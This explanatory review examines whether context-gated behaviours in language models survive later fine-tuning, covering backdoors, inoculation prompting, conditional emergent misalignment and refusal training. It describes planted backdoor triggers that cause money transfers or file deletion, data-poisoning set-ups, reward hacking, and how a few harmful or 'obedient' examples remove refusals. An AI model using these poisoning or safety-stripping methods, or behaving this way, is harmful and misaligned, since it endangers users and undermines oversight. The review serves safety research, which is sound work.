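# Whether context-gated safety properties survive later fine-tuning

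## Context-gated behaviour and the question of later fine-tuning

A large language model can learn to behave one way when its input has a certain feature and another way when it doesn't. Developers and attackers both make use of this, and it also happens by accident. Other people usually train the model further (fine-tuning), on new data and for new purposes, which may disturb the boundary between the two behaviours.

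Suppose a model is trained on thousands of pieces of reckless advice about extreme sports, all under the same system prompt (text that whoever runs the model places before the conversation, usually to set the model's role). *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) used the prompt "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." After such training, the model readily gives bad advice when the prompt is present and does so much less when it is absent. The question is how the model behaves without the prompt after someone else fine-tunes it on ordinary material, perhaps without knowing that the prompt exists.

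Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested a small version of this case. They trained three open models, of 8 to 32 billion parameters, on the sports data and then asked each model eight open-ended questions. A second language model judged whether the answers were misaligned (harmful or hostile to people). Almost none were misaligned without the system prompt, but 28.9% to 40.4% were with it, depending on the model. One more round of training, on 200 everyday instructions, only partly reduced the rate with the prompt. A paying customer might train on many more examples, so this run doesn't settle whether context-gated behaviour survives later fine-tuning.

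### Three forms of context gate

A context gate is a learned dependence of a behaviour on some feature of the input. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, write the ideal case as a function with two branches. Let f(x) be the model's usual output on input x, let U(x) be the special output, and let A(T, x) equal 1 when the trigger T is present in x. The gated model then produces

U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise.

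Real models only approximate this. They detect the trigger using weights shared with everything else they have learned, rather than a separate line of code, and many near matches set off the behaviour some of the time.

The sports model's misbehaviour is confined to a particular context. The best-known example of this kind of misbehaviour is the backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, typically because an attacker added suitable examples to the training data. Li and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 attack on image classifiers. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents that operate software tools. A mention of Reykjavik or an address from a certain network range could trigger a money transfer or delete a file. The trigger can also be formatting. *Semantic Containment as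 a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes models that learned to give bad medical advice from examples in which the request asked for an answer between start and end tags. The models then gave misaligned answers when a request asked for the tags and reverted to aligned ones when it did not.

Subject matter can gate a behaviour even when the training data contains no trigger phrase. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and no other dish did. With 20% of the recipes poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to the question "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question continued "in the maritime industry".

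Safe behaviour or a capability can also be gated. In one of the tasks that Li and colleagues built, a marker in the system prompt makes the model refuse harmful requests; in another, a marker unlocks medical answers that the model otherwise replaces with a disclaimer. Password-locked models similarly hide a capability until the prompt contains a password. Ordinary refusal training also creates a gate, in a looser sense. A model that explains how to bake bread but declines to explain how to build a bomb has learned a gate that depends on the harmfulness of the request.

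In the remaining form, the same act is proper in one setting and improper in another. An assistant may send a user's health record to the user's doctor but should keep it out of an email to the user's employer. No single word marks the boundary, so the model has to work out the setting from the roles of the people involved and the purpose of the exchange. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) studies this ability under the name of contextual privacy.

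### Two rates and four outcomes

Two numbers describe a gate. The triggered rate is how often the gated behaviour appears when the gating feature is present, and the untriggered rate is how often the same behaviour appears when the feature is absent. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, with S for the event that the behaviour occurs, T⁺ for inputs with the trigger and T⁻ for inputs without it, these are

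triggered rate = P(S | T⁺), untriggered rate = P(S | T⁻).

Their backdoors started out at about 100% and 0%. Most gates are much less sharp, as the sports models show.

Measuring misbehaviour only with the trigger, or only without it, can mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of reward hacking (answers that game the scoring of a task) under a system prompt that asked for it. Replacing four fifths of the data with clean examples under a normal assistant prompt raised the rate of misaligned answers under the reward-hacking prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, but did not change the rate under the normal prompt. A developer who tested only the untriggered rate would have concluded that the clean data did no harm. Testing only the triggered rate can mislead just as easily, since a model that misbehaves in 40% of triggered answers both before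 and after later training looks stable even if it has begun to misbehave everywhere else.

Reporting only the difference between the rates does not help. A model with rates of 40% and 30% misbehaves by default, while one with rates of 11% and 1% hardly misbehaves at all, yet both have a gap of ten points.

Later fine-tuning can leave a gate in any of four conditions. The figures in the following table are invented and describe a gated behaviour like that of the sports model.

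| Condition | Triggered rate | Untriggered rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before later fine-tuning | 40% | 1% |
| The gate holds | 39% | 1% |
| The gate opens: the behaviour becomes unconditional | 40% | 30% |
| The gate closes: the behaviour fades even in its own context | 4% | 1% |
| The trigger comes to fire a different behaviour | 4% (a new behaviour appears in 35% of triggered answers) | 1% |

The last two rows have the same pair of rates, so a low triggered rate alone cannot establish that the model has stopped reacting to the trigger. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when they installed a second backdoor on top of a first. In some runs, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead. They could tell because they scored every trigger against both planted actions and separately recorded whether the model produced a phrase showing it had recognised the trigger.

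Whether opening or closing the gate does harm depends on the gated behaviour. For the sports model, opening is dangerous and closing would be welcome. If a model refuses only when a safety marker is present, closing removes that protection. With a privacy norm, opening means that the assistant shares the health record no matter who asks.

The untriggered rate also depends on which prompts the tester chooses, because nearly any prompt counts as "without the trigger". In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore average over several families of prompts that do not request the behaviour, and call the result leakage. Africa and Holmes use the word in much the same sense. However, their "trigger rate" averages over the training prompt, two paraphrases and two versions with one word changed, so it is not the rate for the exact trigger. Comparing figures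 from different papers therefore requires some care.

Tests also need a comparison model that never had the safety training. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports on models whose safety training taught them to ignore misleading cues in a prompt. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, all of them followed the cues more often, but so did the original model without safety training. Once the researchers subtracted the original model's increase, the relapse in every version of Google's Gemma model was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. Without this comparison, they would have mistaken a general effect of fine-tuning for a loss of what the safety training had taught.

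### Emergent misalignment

The possibility that a gate might open is more worrying because fine-tuning on narrow data can have broad effects, as Betley and colleagues found in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on Python tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code that the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

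Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it openly and for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment. They proposed that an assistant who gives flawed code to a teacher need not be malicious, so this training doesn't teach the model to be malicious in general.

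Dubiński and colleagues later trained a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the teaching dataset. It still gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero under both conditions. The misalignment in GPT-4.1 was therefore gated by context rather than absent, though the effect was barely present in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. They call such misalignment conditional because it shows only when the prompt resembles the training context.

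Other work from 2026 makes emergent misalignment look less general than the first reports suggested. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across test questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the same harmful content from advice requests to coding tasks, or the reverse, significantly lowered the rate of misalignment, and argues that the effect may not exist in every setting. A finding about one dataset and one model is therefore weak evidence about others.

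Some developers now create gates deliberately to contain the spread. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes the method behind the sports example. The training prompt requests the bad behaviour so that the model associates the behaviour with the request. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used this method in training Claude Opus 4.6, so whether such a gate survives further training matters in practice for models already in use.

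### How models are trained again, and by whom

Most later training takes one of two forms. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the trainer supplies prompts with the answers the model should give and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. For a prompt x and a target answer made of tokens (word fragments) y₁, y₂, …, the training lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over the answer's tokens. Each term is larger when the model gives that token a lower probability, based on everything before it. The answers can come from any source, including people or other models, so the training can make the model more likely to produce text it would never have written on its own.

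In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal (such as an automatic check that a program passes its tests) scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the trigger never occurs in the training prompts, the gated behaviour will hardly ever appear, so there is almost nothing for the reward to discourage. Any change in how often the trigger produces the behaviour must then come indirectly, through weights that the gate shares with whatever the training rewards.

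Many of the experiments on gates save computing power with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. The shorter dimension of B and A is called the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers; at rank 32, which Africa and Holmes used, B and A together hold 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Because W is unchanged, removing BA restores the earlier model. But freezing W doesn't protect a gate while BA is in place, because the model's behaviour depends on the sum.

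A model's own developer is normally the first to train it further. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) imitate this sequence in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They taught a base model about a special context in which unsafe behaviour is permitted, trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned this context, and finally fine-tuned it on risky advice. What the model learned in the first stage could help only if it lasted through the second. A developer at least knows what the gate is, and can measure the rate of unsafe behaviour with and without it after each stage.

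Customers are in a worse position, because they have no list of the gates in a model and no particular reason to test for them. Companies that keep their weights private often let customers fine-tune a model through an interface, where the customer uploads examples and gets access to the altered model. Goel and colleagues trained five OpenAI models this way. Their data included real customer-support conversations, the sort of material a business would upload without thinking about safety.

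When a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can train it further, deliberately remove or accidentally weaken its safeguards, and publish the result for others to build on. Huang and colleagues consider someone who downloads a model that an attacker has backdoored. This person doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour it sets off, and has never seen the poisoned data. They can fine-tune the model and check that it behaves well on ordinary inputs, but unless they happen to guess the trigger, they cannot measure how often it produces the backdoored behaviour, before or after fine-tuning.

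## What research on forgetting predicts for a context gate

If someone fine-tunes a model without knowing about its gate, any change to the gate is a side effect of learning something else. Researchers have studied this kind of side effect since the 1980s as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on something new. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network sums that add one, then sums that add two, and found that the second round of training destroyed most of what it had learned in the first.

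A network stores everything it learns in the same weights, and nothing in the second round of training keeps those weights at the values the old task depends on. Most remedies either mix old examples into the new training (replay) or limit how much the weights can change. Elastic weight consolidation does the latter by penalising changes to weights that mattered for the old task.

Research on forgetting usually measures only accuracy on the old task. A gate has two rates that can change independently, so the predictions from this research need some adapting before they apply to gates.

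### Interference in a single training step

Write θ for all the model's weights, L_old for its loss on the old task and L_new for its loss on the new one. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply a loss rises as each weight increases. A training step of size η on the new task replaces θ with θ − η∇L_new. If the step is small enough to treat the old loss as a straight slope, then

L_old(θ − η∇L_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − η ∇L_old · ∇L_new,

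so the old loss changes by about −η times the dot product of the two gradients. To get the dot product, multiply the two slopes for each weight and add up the results. In a model with only two weights and gradients of (2, −1) and (−1, 1), it is −3, and a step of size 0.01 raises the old loss by about 0.03.

Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, defined transfer as a positive value of this product, where a step on one example also improves the other, and interference as a negative value. Both effects require the two examples to share weights, so separating a network's tasks to prevent interference also prevents transfer.

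The formula predicts forgetting fairly well in language models. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen and Llama models, of 1 to 7 billion parameters, on questions the models had got wrong and checked which correct answers the models lost. Among the questions the models had originally got right, they ranked those with a negative dot product by how negative it was. On the exam benchmark MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 36.0% of its answers in the most negative third and 0.9% in the third closest to zero. Most other combinations of model and benchmark showed a similar contrast, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost similar shares of its answers to medical questions in the two thirds (12.6% and 11.1%).

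Yang and colleagues also split the dot product into the contributions of individual parameters. Typically, 50% to 75% of parameters contributed to forgetting and the rest counteracted it. For the large Qwen model on MMLU, the negative contributions summed to −1,242 and the positive ones to +710. Forgetting is therefore the net effect of two large sums over the whole network, so a trainer is unlikely to preserve a gate just by leaving a few weights unchanged.

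For a gate, the formula has to be applied twice. Let L_in be the loss for keeping the gated behaviour when the trigger is present, and L_out the loss for keeping the usual behaviour when it is absent. A step of later fine-tuning changes them by about

−η ∇L_in · ∇L_new and −η ∇L_out · ∇L_new.

Repeated steps with a negative first product close the gate, and repeated steps with a negative second product open it. Ordinary helpful examples train the model toward much the same answers as L_out, so their second product should be positive or close to zero. The first product depends on how much processing the model shares between triggered inputs and all other inputs.

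### When the tasks share representations

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, worked out the effect of such overlap in a simplified network. They had found that most forgetting in image classifiers comes from the layers nearest the output. Their simplified network therefore keeps its internal features g₁, g₂, … fixed during the second task and trains only the weights that combine them into an output f(x). One step on the new examples x′ then changes the output for an old input x by

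Δf(x) = −η Σ K(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′), where K(x, x′) = Σ gⱼ(x) gⱼ(x′).

K measures how far the two inputs activate the same features. If it is zero for every new example, the old outputs can't change, so the network forgets nothing. A second task identical to the first overlaps with it completely but causes no forgetting, because the network is just training further on the same task. Forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity, where the tasks share features but require different outputs.

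*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) distinguishes how similar tasks are in their features from how similar they are in their readout (how the network turns features into answers). When either similarity was held fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of the other. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two were about equal.

A gate seems vulnerable by this measure. A question has the same language, subject and format with or without the trigger, yet the gate requires opposite answers. Training on ordinary questions should therefore push the triggered answers towards ordinary behaviour as well. The size of this effect depends on the error term ∂L/∂f(x′), which is small if the model already answers the new examples well, and on how distinctly the model represents the trigger. Ramasesh and colleagues found that the first task affects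 how distinctly a model represents different inputs. A classifier that had to tell animals from objects in its first task represented them differently, and later training on objects then did less damage to its animal classes than to its object classes. Training the gate on examples both with and without the trigger might protect it in the same way.

Larger models may also have more capacity to keep tasks separate. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between gradients from general text and the gradient of a task that the researchers injected into training. This similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and less than 0.0001 in one with a billion. If this carries over to fine-tuning, a step on unrelated data should barely change a gate in a large model.

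But a product near zero at the start of fine-tuning need not stay there. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, consider fine-tuning that starts at right angles to the few directions in weight space on which a safety behaviour depends. The first-order formula predicts no damage. However, the gradient changes as the weights move, and if the loss surface curves in a particular way, the path bends towards the sensitive directions. Under their conditions, the distance moved along those directions grows at least in proportion to γt², where t is training time and γ measures the bending. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it is at least proportional to

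λ(γt²)² = λγ²t⁴,

where λ measures how sharply the behaviour depends on those directions. Doubling the training time would multiply this quantity by sixteen.

The result covers only early training, and it assumes the bending and a model that starts perfect at the behaviour. It is a good reason not to assume that if a short run is harmless, a long one will be too. It also counts any departure from the trained behaviour as damage, so it can't be used to tell whether a gate opens or closes.

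One finding in language models conflicts with the rule that similar tasks interfere. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared tasks by their function vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that represent the task it is carrying out. The model forgot more of the old task when the old and new tasks' vectors were less alike. They suspected that new training leaves the old skill intact but makes it harder for the model to select.

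### Behaviour that is masked, not erased

Kotha and colleagues (2023) had proposed this kind of explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. A prompt rarely states exactly which task it poses, so the model in effect has to guess. Writing τ for the possible tasks, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, τ) · P(τ | x).

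P(y | x, τ) is the model's skill at a task, and P(τ | x) is its estimate of which task the prompt calls for. On this account, fine-tuning mostly shifts the estimate towards the tasks in the new data and leaves the skills in place. Kotha and colleagues tested this by making prompts look less like the fine-tuning data, such as by translating them out of English, and recovered some abilities that the models seemed to have lost. Translation also brought back harmful answers that safety training had suppressed.

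Jiang and colleagues tested the same idea inside the model. They computed a task's function vector from ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), chosen for their effect on the task. After fine-tuning a model on other tasks, they added the old task's original vector to its internal activity. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, rose by 7.3 points on average. Subtracting the vector of the newly trained task also helped, in one case raising the score from 39.5 to 49.1. They tried five layers and reported the best, which somewhat overstates the benefit, but adding a single vector could hardly have supplied a skill the model had lost.

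Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, made a similar argument using factual knowledge. They trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

To find out whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. A model that had lost the facts in the other half couldn't have relearned them from the half it was retrained on. But accuracy returned to almost 100% for models taken from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of training. They call this spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps the knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability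 to apply it to the task.

Safety training showed the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples, devised in earlier work, that recast the assistant as an absolutely obedient agent. The share of a standard set of harmful requests that the model resisted fell from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten refusals raised that share to about 99%. Ten examples are too few to reteach what the model learned from a large body of safety data, so most of that learning had probably survived. But the requests in such test sets resemble each other, so the ten refusals might have taught the model a simple rule that covers them.

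In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced the cause of the hiding in a small model trained on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, whose answers never overlapped. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's range. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

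For each old fact i, they divided the change in the model's output scores since the start of fine-tuning into two parts:

change in scores for fact i = s(t) + rᵢ(t),

where s(t) is the average change over all the old facts of the same type and rᵢ(t) is the remainder peculiar to one fact. Subtracting s(t) removed the collapse completely and left only the slow decline. The shared part had been adding the same bias to every old fact, in favour of the new answers, and so hid facts that the model could still tell apart. Only the individual remainders eroded the facts themselves.

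The shared part arises because the facts' internal keys overlap. In a simplified version of the model, each key combines a component common to all facts with one specific to that fact, and any two keys overlap by roughly the same amount, α. A training step on the new facts therefore moves every old fact's internal state by about −α times the average error on the new facts. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shift starts to interfere with them and training reverses it. This reversal depends on a normalisation step that keeps the size of the internal state fixed, which all current language models have.

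The reversal did not always happen in a real language model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Recall of old facts recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people. When the new facts were about real products, whose type hints at their maker, the shift kept helping the model predict the answers, and recall never recovered by itself. Palit and colleagues then removed the single strongest direction from each weight update, which restored recall of most of the old facts. A customer's fine-tuning data is probably more like the product facts than the invented people, because its examples share a format and tone that help predict the answers.

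If gated behaviour is masked in the same way, it may still be there when the triggered rate is low after fine-tuning, and further training or a differently worded prompt might bring it back. The timing of the test also matters. Jiang and colleagues saw one model's score on a counting test fall to 67% of its starting value, then rise to 122% two training tasks later. Masking can also affect wanted behaviour, as in the Llama experiment, where ten examples masked the model's restraint.

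### A toy gate

An invented gate, small enough to work out by hand, shows how these kinds of change affect the two rates. Let c be 1 in the gated context and 0 everywhere else. Let the log-odds of misbehaviour, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) where p is its probability, be

b + w·c, with b = −5 and w = 7.

The model misbehaves 0.7% of the time outside the context (log-odds of −5) and 88% of the time inside it (log-odds of 2). Later training can change b, which affects every input, or w, which affects only inputs in the context.

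| Change | Outside the context | Inside the context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (b = −5, w = 7) | 0.7% | 88% | |
| b moves to −8 | 0.03% | 27% | The gate closes |
| b moves to −1 | 27% | 99.8% | The gate opens |
| w shrinks to 3 | 0.7% | 12% | The gate closes |

The first two changes correspond to masking. In terms of task inference, b is the model's initial leaning towards the misbehaving task, and w is the weight of the evidence from the context. Fine-tuning that shifts the guess for all prompts changes b but not w, much as the shared bias in Palit and colleagues' experiments did not alter the individual facts. The last row is closer to erosion, because the link between the context and the behaviour has weakened. The triggered rate falls in both cases where the gate closes, but after a shift in b the link is still at full strength, so moving b back restores the gate.

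The toy gate also shows why harmless data may do very little. For a harmless answer, the loss is −log(1 − p), whose slope is p with respect to b and p·c with respect to w. Ordinary examples have c = 0, so they don't change w. They lower b, but only in proportion to p, which is already 0.7%. With steps of size 0.1, lowering b from −1 to −5 takes about 1,500 steps, and lowering it from −5 to −8 takes about 28,000. A model that already behaves well outside the context has little left to learn from examples of good behaviour there. Real models have many shared features instead of a single b, so the toy gate probably overstates how stable their gates are.

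The same gate can be written another way:

2 − 7(1 − c).

This again gives log-odds of 2 inside the context and −5 outside, so the two versions behave identically on every input. But here the model misbehaves by default, and the 7 is the restraint it has learned to apply outside the context. If the 7 shrinks to 2, the log-odds outside rise to 0 and the model misbehaves there 50% of the time, while the rate inside stays at 88%. Shrinking the learned term therefore makes the misbehaviour close to unconditional, whereas in the first version it made the model safer.

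Forgetting should therefore close a gate if the model learned misbehaviour as the exception, and open it if the model learned restraint as the exception. The experiments on later fine-tuning can test this. We can't tell which kind of gate a model has by measuring the two rates before fine-tuning, but its training history gives some indication. A well-behaved model that learned to give reckless sports advice under one system prompt probably learned the advice as an exception. A model that first became harmful everywhere, and then learned from clean examples to behave well in ordinary conversations, may have learned restraint as the exception.

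The prediction covers only forgetting. New training can also open a gate of either kind by teaching misbehaviour, which raises b. If a gate opens after fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, that is weak evidence that its restraint was fragile.

### Contrasting data and the trigger

The harmless examples in a model's training history can determine whether it forms a gate at all. Clarke and colleagues showed this by keeping the poisoned examples fixed and changing only the harmless ones.

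In one experiment, researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that consisted of numbers, so the data contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it everyday questions. This copy never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael.

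Next, they kept the poisoned examples the same and mixed in lists that the original model had written, without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 of these clean lists, the model answered in German on 72.0% of the questions that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

Longer training doesn't explain the rise. The model still produced no German when it trained on the same 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists raised the rate to at most 4.0%. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean lists, the rate went back to 0%. It was also 0% when the researchers removed the names from all the examples, which left nothing to distinguish the poisoned lists from the clean ones.

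Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so the model could attribute the German trait to either. Let m be the share of the trait that it attributes to the task and g the share it attributes to the trigger. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. Leaving out random noise, the fit minimises

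n_p(1 − m − g)² + q·n_c·m² + k_m·m² + k_g·g².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where m and g should add up to the whole trait. The second is the error on the clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait. The last two are penalties for moving away from the original model. The task affects the model's internal activity much more strongly than a mere name does, so the model can attribute the trait to the task with a smaller change in its weights, and k_m is much smaller than k_g. At the minimum,

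n_p(1 − m − g) = (k_m + q·n_c)·m = k_g·g,

and solving for g gives

g = 1 / (1 + k_g/n_p + k_g/(k_m + q·n_c)).

Clarke and colleagues set k_m to 50 and k_g to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, g is 0.03. The model has attributed almost all of the trait to continuing lists, which everyday questions don't involve. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises g to 0.76, because attributing the trait to the task would cause an error on every one of them. More clean data can't raise g beyond 0.77, a limit set by the number of poisoned examples.

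The formula also accounts for an experiment that kept the total at 30,000 lists. German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to 0% when all or none of them were. Other results don't fit the formula. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller Google model, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, although the formula keeps g near zero in that case. The formula also leaves out the training algorithm, even though Gemma learned to answer Michael in German with the usual optimiser, AdamW, but never with plain gradient descent.

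The same logic applies to the reward-hacking experiment, where the trigger was a system prompt and adding clean answers to the hacking examples raised misalignment from 6.7% to 15.7%. The only instruction in the prompt was to pass the grading script, which is a form of inoculation prompting. Under this prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before training, so training on the hacking examples alone (6.7%) had hardly any effect. After training on the mixture, the model also gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time under a different but similar prompt.

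The type of clean data mattered here too, but less. The rate under the original prompt was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the clean answers and 6.0% when mathematics problems replaced them. Each setting had only three runs. The researchers measured each run at the point in training where its rate under the inoculation prompt was highest, which makes the absolute rates somewhat high, though they applied the same rule to every mixture.

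When the poisoned data is strong enough to change the model everywhere, clean data can instead help confine the change to prompts that contain a trigger. After fine-tuning on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with no trigger, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 19% to 25% of unrelated questions. In other runs, the researchers put an inoculation prompt on the same number of risky examples and added 30,000 ordinary examples without it. Those models gave misaligned answers 49% to 54% of the time with the prompt. Without it, the rate was 3% to 5%, about the same as in the original model.

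An image classifier behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. When the training data included no clean versions of those digits, the classifier also labelled 83.5% of the clean ones as 7. Adding clean versions to the training data removed this error, but the patch still triggered the label 7.

These models may have tied the behaviour directly to the trigger, because the clean examples were present from the start. If they instead learned the behaviour broadly and then learned from the clean data to suppress it, as first appears, their gates would be liable to open. Measurements inside the German-speaking model favour the direct explanation, at least for that trait. Close to the output, fine-tuning had moved the model's internal state strongly in the direction associated with German when the prompt mentioned Michael,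 and almost at right angles to that direction when it mentioned someone else. This looks as if fine-tuning added German for Michael, as in the first version of the toy gate. But the measurement doesn't rule out the other version, because the result would look the same if earlier layers created a push towards German and cancelled it for everyone else.

Clarke and colleagues mixed the poisoned and clean data in a single run, whereas later fine-tuning presents them in sequence. After a first stage on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the same equations give an m of 0.96 and a g of 0.03. Suppose a second stage uses only the 100,000 clean examples, with the penalties now holding the model near its new starting point. The clean examples contain no trigger, so they drive m almost to zero and leave g at 0.03. In the regression, clean data that arrives later neither creates a gate nor weakens an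 existing one. Replay would change this, because mixing old gated examples into the new training recreates the mixture that raised g to 0.76.

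## Refusal training under later fine-tuning, and methods to preserve it

Researchers have tested replay and other remedies for forgetting most thoroughly on refusals, a gate that nearly every chat model has. The gating feature is the content of the request, and the gated behaviour is refusing. The triggered rate is therefore the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the untriggered rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses by mistake (over-refusal). The model helps with harmful requests if this gate closes, and refuses harmless ones as well if it opens.

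Most papers report the opposite of the triggered rate, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The two rates don't quite add up to 100%, because a confused or off-topic answer is neither a refusal nor harmful.

A prompt either contains a trigger phrase or it doesn't, but harmfulness is a matter of degree, and the model has to judge it from the meaning of the whole request. For example, a question about killing a process on a server uses the same verb as a question about killing a person. Many harmless and harmful requests are this similar, so a small shift in the boundary between them can cause the model to misclassify a lot of requests. However, a gate on content is easier to test than a backdoor, because anyone can write harmful requests without knowing a secret trigger.

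A chat model usually learns to answer questions in general before safety training teaches it to refuse some of them. Refusal is the exception to its general behavior. This also suggests that if later fine-tuning makes the model forget its safety training, it will answer questions it was trained to refuse.

### Early evidence that refusals are fragile

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long superseded. Some runs used 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Others used ten examples that were not overtly harmful but trained the model to put obedience first, the same kind of data that Zheng and colleagues later used to study relearned refusals. The rest used ordinary instruction data, such as the Alpaca dataset.

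The test set had 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request. The obedience examples had much the same effect on both models. Ordinary data also weakened refusals, though less.

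Qi and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the effect of ordinary data. The model might forget its safety training, or helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict, so that practice at being helpful makes the model less harmless. In the second case, the model learns to comply more readily but doesn't necessarily forget anything.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced the fragility to the opening words of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% to 16.4%, depending on the phrase, when the researchers started its answer with a refusal phrase and let it continue. A model with no safety training therefore looks fairly safe when its answer starts with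 a refusal.

They also measured how far safety training had changed the model at each position in an answer. For a harmful request x with a harmful answer y₁, y₂, … already written, they computed

D(π_safe(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁))

at every position k. Here π_safe and π_base are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had mostly changed how answers begin. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

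The usual training methods make this outcome likely because they give the model little or no practice at stopping partway through a harmful response. People who write example refusals don't start by complying and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that the reward would penalise.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples therefore needs to change only the first few words of an answer. With 100 such examples, the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each step used 64 examples, so after six steps the model had seen each one about four times. The loss, its gradient and the resulting change in output were all largest at the first few token positions. Qi and colleagues proposed limiting how much fine-tuning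 can change the probabilities of the initial tokens, and adding safety examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal.

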